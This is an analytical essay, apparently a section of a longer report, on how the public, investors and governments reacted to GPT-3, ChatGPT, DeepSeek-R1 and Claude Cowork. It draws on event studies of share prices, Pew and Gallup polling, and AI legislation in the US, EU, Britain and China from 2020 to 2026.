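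Investors had no obvious share to buy or sell, because OpenAI was privately held. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020, and Nvidia made the chips used to train such models. Analysts do not usually attribute any move in either company's shares to GPT-3. A small effect would be hard to find, because the pandemic was moving technology shares far more.

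### Laboratories in the United States and China

AI companies reacted much faster, mostly by building larger models. In April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper, Huawei and its partners presented a Chinese-language model with up to 200 billion parameters. The state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced one with 1.75 trillion that June, but its design used only part of the network at a time, so its size is not comparable with the others. Microsoft and Nvidia announced one with 530 billion in October. Google demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but did not open it to the public.

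GPT-3 also worried some of the people who had worked on it. Dario Amodei and several of his co-authors on the GPT-3 paper left OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic, which went on to build large models too. They said they wanted to put more weight on safety as models grew.

Taking part in this race was expensive. Training GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computation, according to Brown and colleagues, while GPT-2 had taken tens. An independent researcher could copy GPT-2, as Leahy had, but only a large company or a state-backed institute could hope to match GPT-3. Few organisations therefore had a practical reason to react, and those that did had little need to tell anyone else.

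### Lawmakers and the first draft of the AI Act

GPT-2 received brief attention in Washington in June 2019, when OpenAI's policy director testified to a House committee about a different problem, deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). GPT-3 had even less effect. The main American AI law of the period, the National AI Initiative Act, took effect in January 2021 and coordinated federal research, but members of Congress had introduced versions of it before GPT-3 existed.

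On 21 April 2021, the European Commission proposed its AI Act, the first broad law on AI from a major government. GPT-3 had by then been available to approved customers for ten months. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring by governments, and set detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Chatbot providers had to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine. Most other systems were subject to no new requirements.

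GPT-3 had no single use, so it fitted this scheme badly. A firm that built a GPT-3 tool to rank job applicants would have had to meet the high-risk rules, but OpenAI, which had made the model and knew most about it, probably would not. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis on how AI researchers share risky work, Shevlane observed that the Commission was regulating how companies use AI in their services, which was far more familiar to states than regulating what scientists create and release.

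Timing partly explains this. The Commission had set out its risk-based approach in a white paper in February 2020, three months before the GPT-3 paper, and on Kingdon's account of slow-moving proposals, the approach was likely to survive. Officials also had some awareness of the gap. In November 2021 the EU's member states wrote a draft that mentioned general-purpose systems for the first time, mainly to specify that selling one would not by itself bring a company under the Act. A further draft in May 2022 proposed duties for the providers of such systems, and legislators added more after ChatGPT was released.

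China's government also responded to this technology before there was a public craze. In January 2022 its internet regulator published draft rules on "deep synthesis" that covered machine-written text as well as deepfakes, and it completed them days before ChatGPT appeared.

### Why ChatGPT succeeded where GPT-3 had not

Open access may have been necessary for mass attention, but it was clearly not enough. Anyone could download GPT-2 from 2019. Restricted access is the simplest explanation for the small reaction to GPT-3, since in 2020 people had to apply to use it and wait for approval, and most applicants were programmers. But OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, and no surge in attention followed in the next twelve months.

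Ease of use better explains why the public reacted less to GPT-3 than to ChatGPT. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so a question did not always get an answer. When Brown and colleagues gave it the first sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies. To get an article, they had to supply three other articles as examples. ChatGPT answered plainly worded questions for free, and it reached a million users in five days. Murayama and colleagues credit its user-friendly interface with bringing in the general public, but they did not test this.

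Image generators offer some independent support. In Murayama and colleagues' data, Midjourney, which turned a short description into a picture, drew 1.3 million tweets in about eight months, far more than GPT-3 drew in almost three years. But AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-2 and then GPT-3, also had a simple interface and more than a million players, and it never became a national topic. People seem to have treated it as a game. A simple interface probably draws wide public attention only when it comes with an obvious use in ordinary life.

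ChatGPT was a better system than the GPT-3 of 2020, because OpenAI had since trained its models to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This training also helped make ChatGPT easy to use, so its effect on the public reaction is hard to separate from that of the chat window, and more data on tweets would not solve this problem. However, OpenAI had offered programmers models trained to follow instructions since January 2022, and the public did not notice them.

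The pandemic is a weaker explanation for the small reaction, because interest in GPT-3 was still low in 2022, when the model remained on sale and the pandemic was receding. Competition for attention might explain the quiet summer of 2020. GPT-3 appeared during the first wave of COVID-19 and in the same week as the murder of George Floyd, so it had little chance of leading the news.

People also didn't need to see harm before they reacted. ChatGPT became famous before it had done any widely noticed damage, and using it was what drew people in. Harm might still matter to lawmakers, who have to justify restrictions, and GPT-2 suggests that even predicted harm can attract the press. GPT-2 was far weaker than GPT-3, but OpenAI's refusal to release it produced a brief burst of alarmed headlines.

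Access, ease of use and a purpose anyone could see probably explain most of the difference between the public reactions to GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT came thirty months after the GPT-3 paper, so a forecaster in 2020 who predicted the technology perfectly could still have been wrong by years about when the public would react. Capability and public reaction need separate forecasts, and public reaction depends on product decisions that a company may make at short notice. OpenAI built ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect anything like the response it got.

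Unlike one of Birkland's sudden disasters, GPT-3 gave officials more than two years to prepare before ChatGPT's release. In May 2020, Brown and colleagues listed fraudulent academic essays among the likely misuses of language models. Schools had that time to plan for machine-written homework, and when ChatGPT arrived, several large American school districts blocked it.

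## ChatGPT, 2022–2025: users, markets, laws and what faded

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, calling it a "low-key research preview". Some employees ran a betting pool on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to one employee's account in The Atlantic, which Willison (2023) quotes. OpenAI's president tweeted that ChatGPT had passed a million users within five days.

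A bet like this is close to a resolvable forecast, and even the most optimistic guess was too low by a factor of ten or more. The story relies on one person's account and gives only the highest guess, so we can't tell how wrong the typical employee was.

Unlike outsiders, these forecasters knew the product, and that may have misled them. They had worked with similar models for months, so putting one in a chat window seemed like a small change. Willison (2025) recalls that OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT, and quotes its president, Greg Brockman, who told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it." The chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it as an early demo with many limitations. He also wrote that language interfaces would be "a big deal", which was right but included no date or number. Many employees outside the project, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch.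 Three years earlier, OpenAI had spent nine months releasing GPT-2 in stages.

The widely cited figures for ChatGPT's early growth rest on weak evidence. In *How popular is ChatGPT?*, Korzekwa (2023) could trace the claim of one million users only to a tweet by Altman, who had a product to promote. The claim of 100 million users in two months came from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, and Korzekwa found no detailed report behind it. The phone game Pokémon GO had grown faster, but Korzekwa still considered ChatGPT an outlier.

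People kept using ChatGPT, although visits to the website dipped in mid-2023 and some commentators wondered whether the novelty had worn off. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, a team of OpenAI economists and a Harvard professor, reports that about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. OpenAI put the number of weekly users at 700 million. The first users were disproportionately men, but that gap narrowed, and growth was faster in poorer countries. Some early resistance faded quickly. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and dropped the ban in May.

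### How investors reacted

Share prices can react within minutes, but they also move for reasons that have nothing to do with the event in question. Economists separate the two with an event study. They choose an event and a window of days around it, work out what the share would probably have done anyway, and subtract that from what it did:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Economists usually estimate a share's expected return from the return of the wider market. They use several earlier months of prices to calculate the share's beta, which measures how strongly it tends to follow the market. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to rise 1.5 percent when the market rises 1 percent. Most versions also allow for a small average drift in the share's price. Finally, economists compare the abnormal return with the share's ordinary daily swings, because a 2 percent move means little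 for a share that moves that much every week.

On 1 May 2023 Dan Rosensweig, the chief executive of Chegg, an American company that sold homework help to students, told investors that ChatGPT was hurting growth in new customers. Chegg's shares fell 48 percent the next day, Higher Ed Dive reported. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell 1.2 percent that day, according to the Associated Press (2023). If Chegg's beta was 1, its expected return was −1.2 percent and its abnormal return was −48 − (−1.2), or −46.8 percent. With a beta of 1.5, its abnormal return would be −46.2 percent. The market adjustment barely matters for a fall this large, but it would matter a great deal for a share that fell 2 percent that day.

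The calculation doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the whole fall, because an abnormal return reflects everything investors learned about the company that day. Chegg had also reported falling revenue and forecast less for the next quarter than analysts expected (Fox Business, *Chegg shares tank on CEO’s AI warning*). The weak forecast may have been partly due to ChatGPT, so the two explanations may overlap.

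Investors judged the threat to Chegg correctly but late, when ChatGPT had already been free to use for five months. Rosensweig said the company saw no noticeable effect on new accounts early in 2023 and that student interest in ChatGPT spiked in March, according to Fortune (2023). An event study of the first two weeks of December 2022 would have missed most of the market reaction. Rosensweig later called himself a "poster child" for disruption by AI. Chegg tried to compete by offering an AI tutor trained on its own questions and answers, but Fortune (2025) reported that it was still under pressure from AI competitors in October 2025, when it was cutting about 45 percent of its staff.

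Nvidia, the chipmaker, moved the other way. On 25 May 2023 its shares rose 24 percent and the S&P 500 rose 0.9 percent, according to Bloomberg News' *AI drives tech rally, outweighing U.S. debt concerns* (2023). Assuming a beta of 1, Nvidia's abnormal return was 23.1 percent. Nvidia triggered the rise by forecasting quarterly revenue 50 percent above analysts' estimates. Randewich and Sanyal (2023) reported that Nvidia accounted for a fifth of all trading in S&P 500 shares that day.

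The Nvidia example also shows a weakness of subtracting the index, which removes a little of the effect that the study is meant to measure. *Stock market today* (Choe, 2023) reported that most shares fell that day, but Nvidia was large enough to pull the market up. Nvidia made up roughly 2 percent of the S&P 500, so its own jump explains about half of the index's rise.

Both of these moves followed company reports rather than the release of a new AI system. Investors seem to have waited for evidence in the accounts before repricing these companies so drastically. They were already paying attention to AI in February 2023, when shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 8 percent in a day after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error.

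### Companies whose staff ChatGPT might replace

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023), a study of many companies, suggests that a broader and quieter reaction started much sooner. It tested whether investors favoured companies whose employees did work that ChatGPT could speed up. The researchers took 19,265 tasks from an American occupational database and used an OpenAI model to assess whether a tool like ChatGPT could at least halve the time each one took. They then used online career profiles to estimate how much of each company's workforce did such tasks. Office work scored high and manual work low. IBM ranked first among the largest American companies.

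The economists sorted companies into five groups by this score and compared the top group with the bottom. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed companies returned 0.44 percentage points more per day than shares in the least exposed, or almost 5 percent over the 11 trading days (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024). The groups' returns had not noticeably diverged before the release, and the gap did not close afterwards. In the paper's 2023 version, it had grown to more than 9 percent by the end of March.

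This reaction was the opposite of Chegg's. Investors apparently expected companies with many exposed workers to save on labor, whereas ChatGPT competed with what Chegg sold. The averages also hide big differences between industries. Publishing and computing companies gained over the two weeks, while finance and transport companies lost. Within real estate, more exposed companies did worse than less exposed ones.

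Other news makes the two-week result harder to interpret. On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, the head of the US central bank signalled slower interest-rate rises, and the S&P 500 gained about 3 percent. If office-based companies are more sensitive to interest rates, they might have gained even without ChatGPT. Eisfeldt and colleagues adjusted for the market and several other known influences on returns. They also compared companies within the same industry and repeated the test without technology companies, and the gap remained. These checks address much of the objection, but probably not all of it, because companies in the same industry can still respond differently to interest rates.

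They also found that occupations with one standard deviation more exposure had about 8 percent fewer job advertisements after ChatGPT's release, and 0.6 percent lower hourly wages. The declines were larger for jobs whose central tasks ChatGPT could do, such as proofreader, than for jobs where it could help with side tasks, such as financial manager. Technology companies were already cutting back on hiring in late 2022, so some of the decline may have had other causes.

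### What Americans told pollsters

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked respondents whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results up to June 2026.

| Year | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) | More concerned, ages 18–29 (%) | More concerned, ages 50–64 (%) |
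|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

Concern rose 14 points between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys and then stayed almost level. Pew ran the first in mid-December 2022, when ChatGPT was two weeks old and already in the news, and the second around the start of August 2023. So the first burst of excitement about ChatGPT had no visible effect on concern, which rose over the following seven and a half months.

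Overall concern about AI has been level since 2023, which is slightly misleading because opinion kept changing. Concern fell by 12 points over three years among people aged 50 to 64 and rose by 13 among those under 30. The share of all adults who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026.

People who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI may seldom think about it unless asked. Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without offering a list. From January to July 2026, the category for the advancement of computers and technology reached 1 percent in April and was below half a percent in every other month (Gallup, 2026). In July, 28 percent named the government or poor leadership and 12 percent named immigration. The technology category is imperfect, since Gallup may count a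 person who fears losing a job to AI under unemployment, but unemployment never exceeded 3 percent. The technology figure was still no higher than 1 percent in the autumn, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

In the two polls, the public leans towards caution on AI but gives politicians little reason to hurry. Most voters would probably agree with a legislator who supports a limit on AI, but few are likely to vote against one who blocks it. Gallup's figures are for 2026, but AI probably didn't rank much higher in 2023, when the public had seen three fewer years of news about it.

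### Governments in 2023

Governments had largely ignored GPT-3. In the twelve months after ChatGPT's release, they produced more AI policy than in any earlier year, though much of it was not binding.

| Date | Event | Effect on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Open letter calls for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4 | None; no major laboratory paused |
| 31 March | Italy's data-protection authority announces an order against ChatGPT | OpenAI blocks Italian users until 28 April |
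| 11 April | China publishes draft rules on generative AI | None until final |
| 16 May | US Senate hearing with Altman | None |
| 30 May | Researchers and executives sign a statement on extinction risk | None |
| 14 June | European Parliament votes for duties on makers of general-purpose models | None until agreed with member states |
| 13 July | China publishes its final rules | Binding from 15 August |
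| 21 July | Seven companies make safety commitments at the White House | Voluntary |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | Binding reports to government for the largest models |
| 1–2 November | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England | None directly |
| 9 December | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | Binding in stages from 2025 |

The fastest binding action came from Italy's privacy regulator, which already enforced the EU's privacy rules and so needed no new law. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. Neither objection concerned whether AI might become uncontrollable. OpenAI restored the service within a month, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

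China was almost as quick with its draft. Officials could build on the "deep synthesis" rules they had just completed. The new rules required providers to respect "core socialist values" and to submit to a security assessment if their services could influence public opinion. The final version was milder. It exempted systems not offered to the Chinese public, and it required providers to take steps to improve the accuracy of training data, whereas the draft had required the data to be accurate. The government wanted to control what chatbots wrote without holding back Chinese developers, who were trying to catch up with OpenAI.

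Talk in the United States was more dramatic than action. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the pause letter eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model than the one behind the first ChatGPT. At the Senate hearing, Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models. Two weeks later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Nvidia's market value first touched $1 trillion the same day, as investors drew very different conclusions from the same progress in AI.

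By the end of 2025 Congress had passed no general law on AI, but Biden's executive order had set some rules. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report their plans and safety-test results when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. It also told federal agencies to work on discrimination, jobs, immigration and cybersecurity, among other things. An executive order doesn't need a vote in Congress, so a later president can cancel it alone.

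At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test advanced models. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks.

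The EU made the most durable change. In early December 2022 the member states were still willing to decide the duties for general-purpose models later. In June 2023 Parliament voted for rules that covered these models directly. That autumn France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly to protect European start-ups. The compromise requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, follow a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk", and their makers must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

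### What governments reversed or delayed

In September 2024 California came close to enacting the first American law aimed at catastrophic harm from AI. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and face lawsuits if they neglected their duties and the model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several prominent Democrats in Congress opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom argued that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, so it would not apply to a small model used in a dangerous setting.

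After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a weaker law, SB 53. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Anyone judging the earlier bill's supporters at the end of 2024 would have concluded that they had plainly failed, though a year later they had partly succeeded.

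President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later he issued a new order calling for American dominance in AI and requiring officials to find and remove policies that stood in its way. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, so forecasters could have predicted the fate of Biden's order mainly by predicting the election.

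Three weeks later, world leaders met in Paris for the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul meetings. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit, widened the agenda to jobs, culture and the environment, and used it to announce €109 billion of investment in France. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The final declaration had about 60 signatories, including China, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

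The EU also eased its plans to regulate AI. In the same week as the Paris summit, the Commission said it would withdraw a proposal on liability for harm from AI. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due in August 2026. The new deadlines would be as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Officials said the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Large European companies had also asked for a pause, and the American government had criticised the EU's technology rules.

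The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the part of the Act that ChatGPT influenced most, took effect on schedule in August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later. The delayed rules on high-risk systems came from the 2021 proposal, which predated ChatGPT. So the EU's slowdown is poor evidence that the policies ChatGPT inspired faded faster than others.

The new institutions mostly survived too, as Downs would have expected. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Both dropped "safety" from their names but continued to test models.

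Downs's account fits the public less well. In *Widening Overton Window*, an online discussion after the pause letter, one participant urged organisations to use their political and public-relations resources at once, before the public "falls back asleep" or the 2024 election poisoned the debate. Another expected a useless law, after which people would forget the issue as the shock of GPT wore off. The urgency was justified, since the most favourable period for federal action lasted less than two years. But public concern barely changed in Pew's surveys, from 52 percent before Biden's order to 50 percent in the year Trump revoked it. American policy changed direction because the government changed, and because AI was too low a priority for voters to restrain either administration.

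### The product and the people who explained it

ChatGPT was almost certainly necessary for the wave of AI policy in 2023. Most of the people who warned about AI then had given similar warnings for years. The Future of Life Institute published its first open letter on AI in 2015, but neither the letter nor the release of GPT-3 led to an international summit. After ChatGPT reached millions of people, some writers on AI risk began to revise their prediction that society would remain indifferent.

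It is harder to say whether ChatGPT would have led to the same policies without those people. Most users found it helpful, and it caused no disaster. Officials could easily have taken this as proof that AI was safe and competed to spread it as quickly as possible. ChatGPT's everyday behaviour, such as writing wedding speeches, did not suggest a risk of human extinction, so something else had to make that connection.

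Britain offers the best evidence that the explanations mattered. On 29 March 2023, two weeks after the release of GPT-4, the government published a "pro-innovation" white paper that proposed no new AI law and no new regulator. By 7 June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a global summit on AI safety. No comparable new model appeared in those ten weeks, but the pause letter spread, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers, and Sunak met the heads of the three leading laboratories shortly before they signed the extinction statement. The white paper may have reflected older views, since work on it began well before GPT-4, and Sunak also wanted an international role for Britain after leaving the EU. Still, the change is hard to attribute to the product alone.

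Pew's data support the same conclusion. Another Pew survey found that only about 18 percent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT by July 2023, yet concern about AI had risen by 14 points overall. It rose by 16 points among people aged 50 and over, who used ChatGPT much less than the young, and by 13 among those under 30. Most of the newly concerned people must have been reacting to what they heard about AI, which includes ordinary news reports (about cheating at school, for example) as well as campaigners' warnings.

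The people explaining AI disagreed with one another. *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, divides them into "doomsayers" worried about extinction, "reformers" worried about present harms such as biased policing and badly paid data work, and "warriors" who talk about competition with China and often have money at stake. Schneier and Sanders side mostly with the reformers, and their labels are not neutral. But the essay shows that some of these groups had been organised for years and that each had its own idea of what governments should do.

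The policies reflected their different priorities. Biden's order required reports on very large training runs, as people worried about catastrophe had wanted, and included measures on discrimination, as reformers had wanted. Politico reported in December 2023 that staff at RAND, a think tank that had received money from a major funder of work on AI risk, had helped shape the reporting requirements. The officials ready to act were privacy regulators in Italy and those responsible for online content in China. As Kingdon's theory would suggest, each government mostly responded to ChatGPT with a concern and tools it already had.

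ChatGPT probably accounts for most of the attention to AI and much of the timing of the policy response, while people who were already prepared account for most of the content of that response. The Paris summit in February 2025 supports this, because AI models were considerably more capable than they had been at the time of the Bletchley summit, yet leaders spent much of the meeting discussing investment.

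## DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: a one-day market shock

Most of the large share-price moves after ChatGPT followed a company's financial report, but DeepSeek-R1 directly set off a fall in January 2025. Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company ever had. The fall came a week after DeepSeek released the model and a month after it had published the cost figure that alarmed investors. Nvidia's shares had recovered three weeks later.

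In late December 2024, DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, released a language model called V3. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American limits on exports to China, and cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips.

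DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and trained it to reason through a problem in writing before answering. Anyone could download R1's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it on their own machines. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a paper from Italy's central bank, Taboga (2026) judges R1 roughly equal to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60.

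| Date | Event | Nvidia share price |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V3 and its training cost | – |
| 6 January 2025 | Nvidia's last record close before the fall | $149.43 |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1; President Trump takes office | No trading (public holiday) |
| 22 January | AI shares rally on news of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure | – |
| 24 January | Last close before the fall | $142.62 |
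| 27 January | DeepSeek's app leads Apple's US download chart; chip shares plunge | $118.51 |
| 18 February | Nvidia trades above its price before the fall | Over $143 |
| 7 April | Low point after Trump announces worldwide tariffs | $86.62 |
| 25 June | New record close | $154.31 |

Nvidia's shares fell 16.9 percent between the close on 24 January and the close on 27 January, calculated from the prices in Athrappully (2025). News reports put the lost market value at either $589 billion or $593 billion. That was more than double the previous record for a one-day loss, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, which also reports a 9.2 percent drop in an index of chip companies. The S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent, so the wider market accounts for little of Nvidia's loss.

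The Japan Times (2025) declared the panic "officially over" when Nvidia passed $143 in February. The shares later fell much further, but their April low came five days after the tariff announcement (Fast Company, 2025). The new record in June (Leswing, *Nvidia shares hit record*) is therefore a poor guide to how long investors worried about DeepSeek.

### Why investors reacted a week late

Some of the delay is easy to explain. American markets were closed on the day of the release, and the inauguration took up most of the news. Stargate then pushed AI shares up, so an event study with a short window around 20 January might well have attributed the rise to R1. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) avoids this by listing R1 twice, once for its release and once for its "market recognition" a week later.

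Machine-learning researchers noticed R1 at once. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of posts on a social network, found that public attention peaked on 27 January and had died down by the beginning of March.

Investors may have needed a week to work out what R1 meant, but Nvidia's quick recovery is evidence against this as the full explanation for the late fall in its share price. If investors had just been slow to recognize real bad news, the price should have stayed down.

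The popularity of DeepSeek's app explains the date of the shock better than anything else does. The app overtook ChatGPT over the weekend, which investors could see without reading a technical report. But fear of a popular rival should have hurt companies with competing chatbots most, and Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, fell only 2.1 percent and Alphabet 4.2 percent, while the chipmaker Broadcom fell 17.4 percent. This explanation also predicts a recovery once the craze passed. There was a recovery, but other explanations predict it too.

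The cost figure explains which shares fell. If a company can train a leading model for a few million dollars, chip sellers lose business while their customers save money. Meta and Amazon, two of the largest buyers, rose by 1.9 and 0.2 percent in Taboga's data. But the figure had been public for a month, so it cannot explain why the fall happened when it did. If investors stopped believing the figure, we would expect shares to recover, and some analysts did dispute it. However, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) found that standard formulas predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for such a model, close to what DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek had been efficient, but its training still followed the usual relationship between a model's size and the computation needed to train it.

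The remaining explanation is that investors changed their minds about the demand for chips, and then changed them back. Each cheap model needs fewer chips, but people may use cheap AI so much more that total demand rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox. On 27 January investors seem to have expected demand to fall. But the big technology companies kept their spending plans, and Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Taboga also estimates that weekly use of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, grew about a hundredfold in the eighteen months after R1.

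The data best support a combination of explanations. The cost figure gave investors a reason to fear for chipmakers, the app drew their attention to it all at once, and their fear about demand faded when chip buyers kept buying. The app's role is the least certain because the evidence for it is almost entirely timing.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that investors had misunderstood R1, Fortune reported. Huang had an interest in that view, and the recovery does not prove him right. If investors on 27 January saw a one-in-three chance that cheap models would halve Nvidia's value, a fall of about 17 percent (1/3 × 50 percent) was justified, and a full recovery would also have been justified once the danger had passed.

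A later Chinese model provides a rough test of the cost explanation. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was also close to the best American models, but Moonshot did not claim to have trained it cheaply. It charged about half as much as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas DeepSeek had charged less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price. The Nasdaq 100 fell about as much as in 2025 (3.1 percent against 3.0), but Nvidia lost only 4.6 percent. The biggest losers were two competing Chinese laboratories, Zhipu AI, which fell 35.1 percent, and MiniMax, which fell 17.1 percent. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the cost claim had driven the fall in chip shares in 2025. Taboga warns that other events, including a flare-up in the war between the United States and Iran, moved prices on the same days. Investors also reacted to Kimi K3 immediately, perhaps because they had learned from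 R1 to watch Chinese releases.

### "Sputnik moment", device bans and export controls

The day before the crash, the technology investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, rejected the label. The comparison is loose because the Soviet Union launched a satellite before the United States had one, whereas OpenAI released o1 months before R1. Americans were shocked by how close a Chinese company had come to matching o1 and how little it seemed to have spent.

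Trump called R1 a "wake-up call", the phrase South Korea's president had used about AlphaGo, and meant much the same by it. He said that American companies had to be "laser-focused on competing to win", but that cheaper methods could also help them. According to eNCA's *Trump warns of 'wake-up call' as low-cost Chinese AI jolts Silicon Valley*, the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, said that DeepSeek's success justified cancelling Biden's rules on AI safety. Trump had revoked Biden's order on the day R1 came out, so R1 cannot have caused the decision, though it gave the administration a new argument for it afterwards.

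Governments moved fastest against the app. Fortune reported that by 6 February, Italy's privacy regulator had blocked it nationwide, and Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had restricted it on government systems. Texas had also banned it from state devices, according to the OECD's *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025). Officials mostly objected that DeepSeek collected users' data and could pass it to the Chinese state. They used existing powers over privacy or their own equipment, and banning the app did not stop anyone else from downloading R1's weights.

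The US Congress did not act until December 2025. Its annual defence act then required the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems within 30 days and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. As of August 2026, Congress had not passed a broader bill to keep AI from "foreign adversaries" out of all federal agencies.

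R1 also became evidence for both sides of the argument over export controls. Since 2022 the United States had tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. CSIS thought R1 showed how quickly Chinese researchers could innovate around the restrictions, and others argued that scarcity had forced DeepSeek to become efficient. Supporters of the controls could quote DeepSeek's own chief executive, who had said the company's problem was never money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips". Elon Musk suspected that DeepSeek had secretly used banned chips, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied with the rules.

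Much of this disagreement depends on what the controls are for. R1 is strong evidence that they could not stop a Chinese company from getting close to the frontier, but weak evidence about whether they slowed China down, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. In April 2025 the administration restricted sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, but in July it said it would allow them again.

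No government appears to have adopted a measure against dangerous AI because of R1. The nearest candidate is a committee of senior officials on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), which the same defence act sets up. Tech Policy Press describes the committee's job as setting policy, and the committee's link to R1 is doubtful. In the short run, R1 probably made safety rules harder to pass in the United States. The head of one technology trade group said the top concern now had to be making sure the country won.

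### The fall in software shares in early 2026

A year later, investors again reacted late to an AI release. Anthropic had offered Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, as a preview since mid-January 2026, according to WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork’s Debut* (2026). Investors panicked only in early February, after Anthropic added plug-ins for particular industries. Some saw these as a possible replacement for widely used business software, according to Zahn's *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (2026).

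Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells information to lawyers, fell 18 percent in a day. According to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*, S&P 500 software and services companies lost $830 billion over six trading days. As with DeepSeek, investors seem to have reacted more to a concrete product for a recognisable group of customers than they had to the underlying technology.

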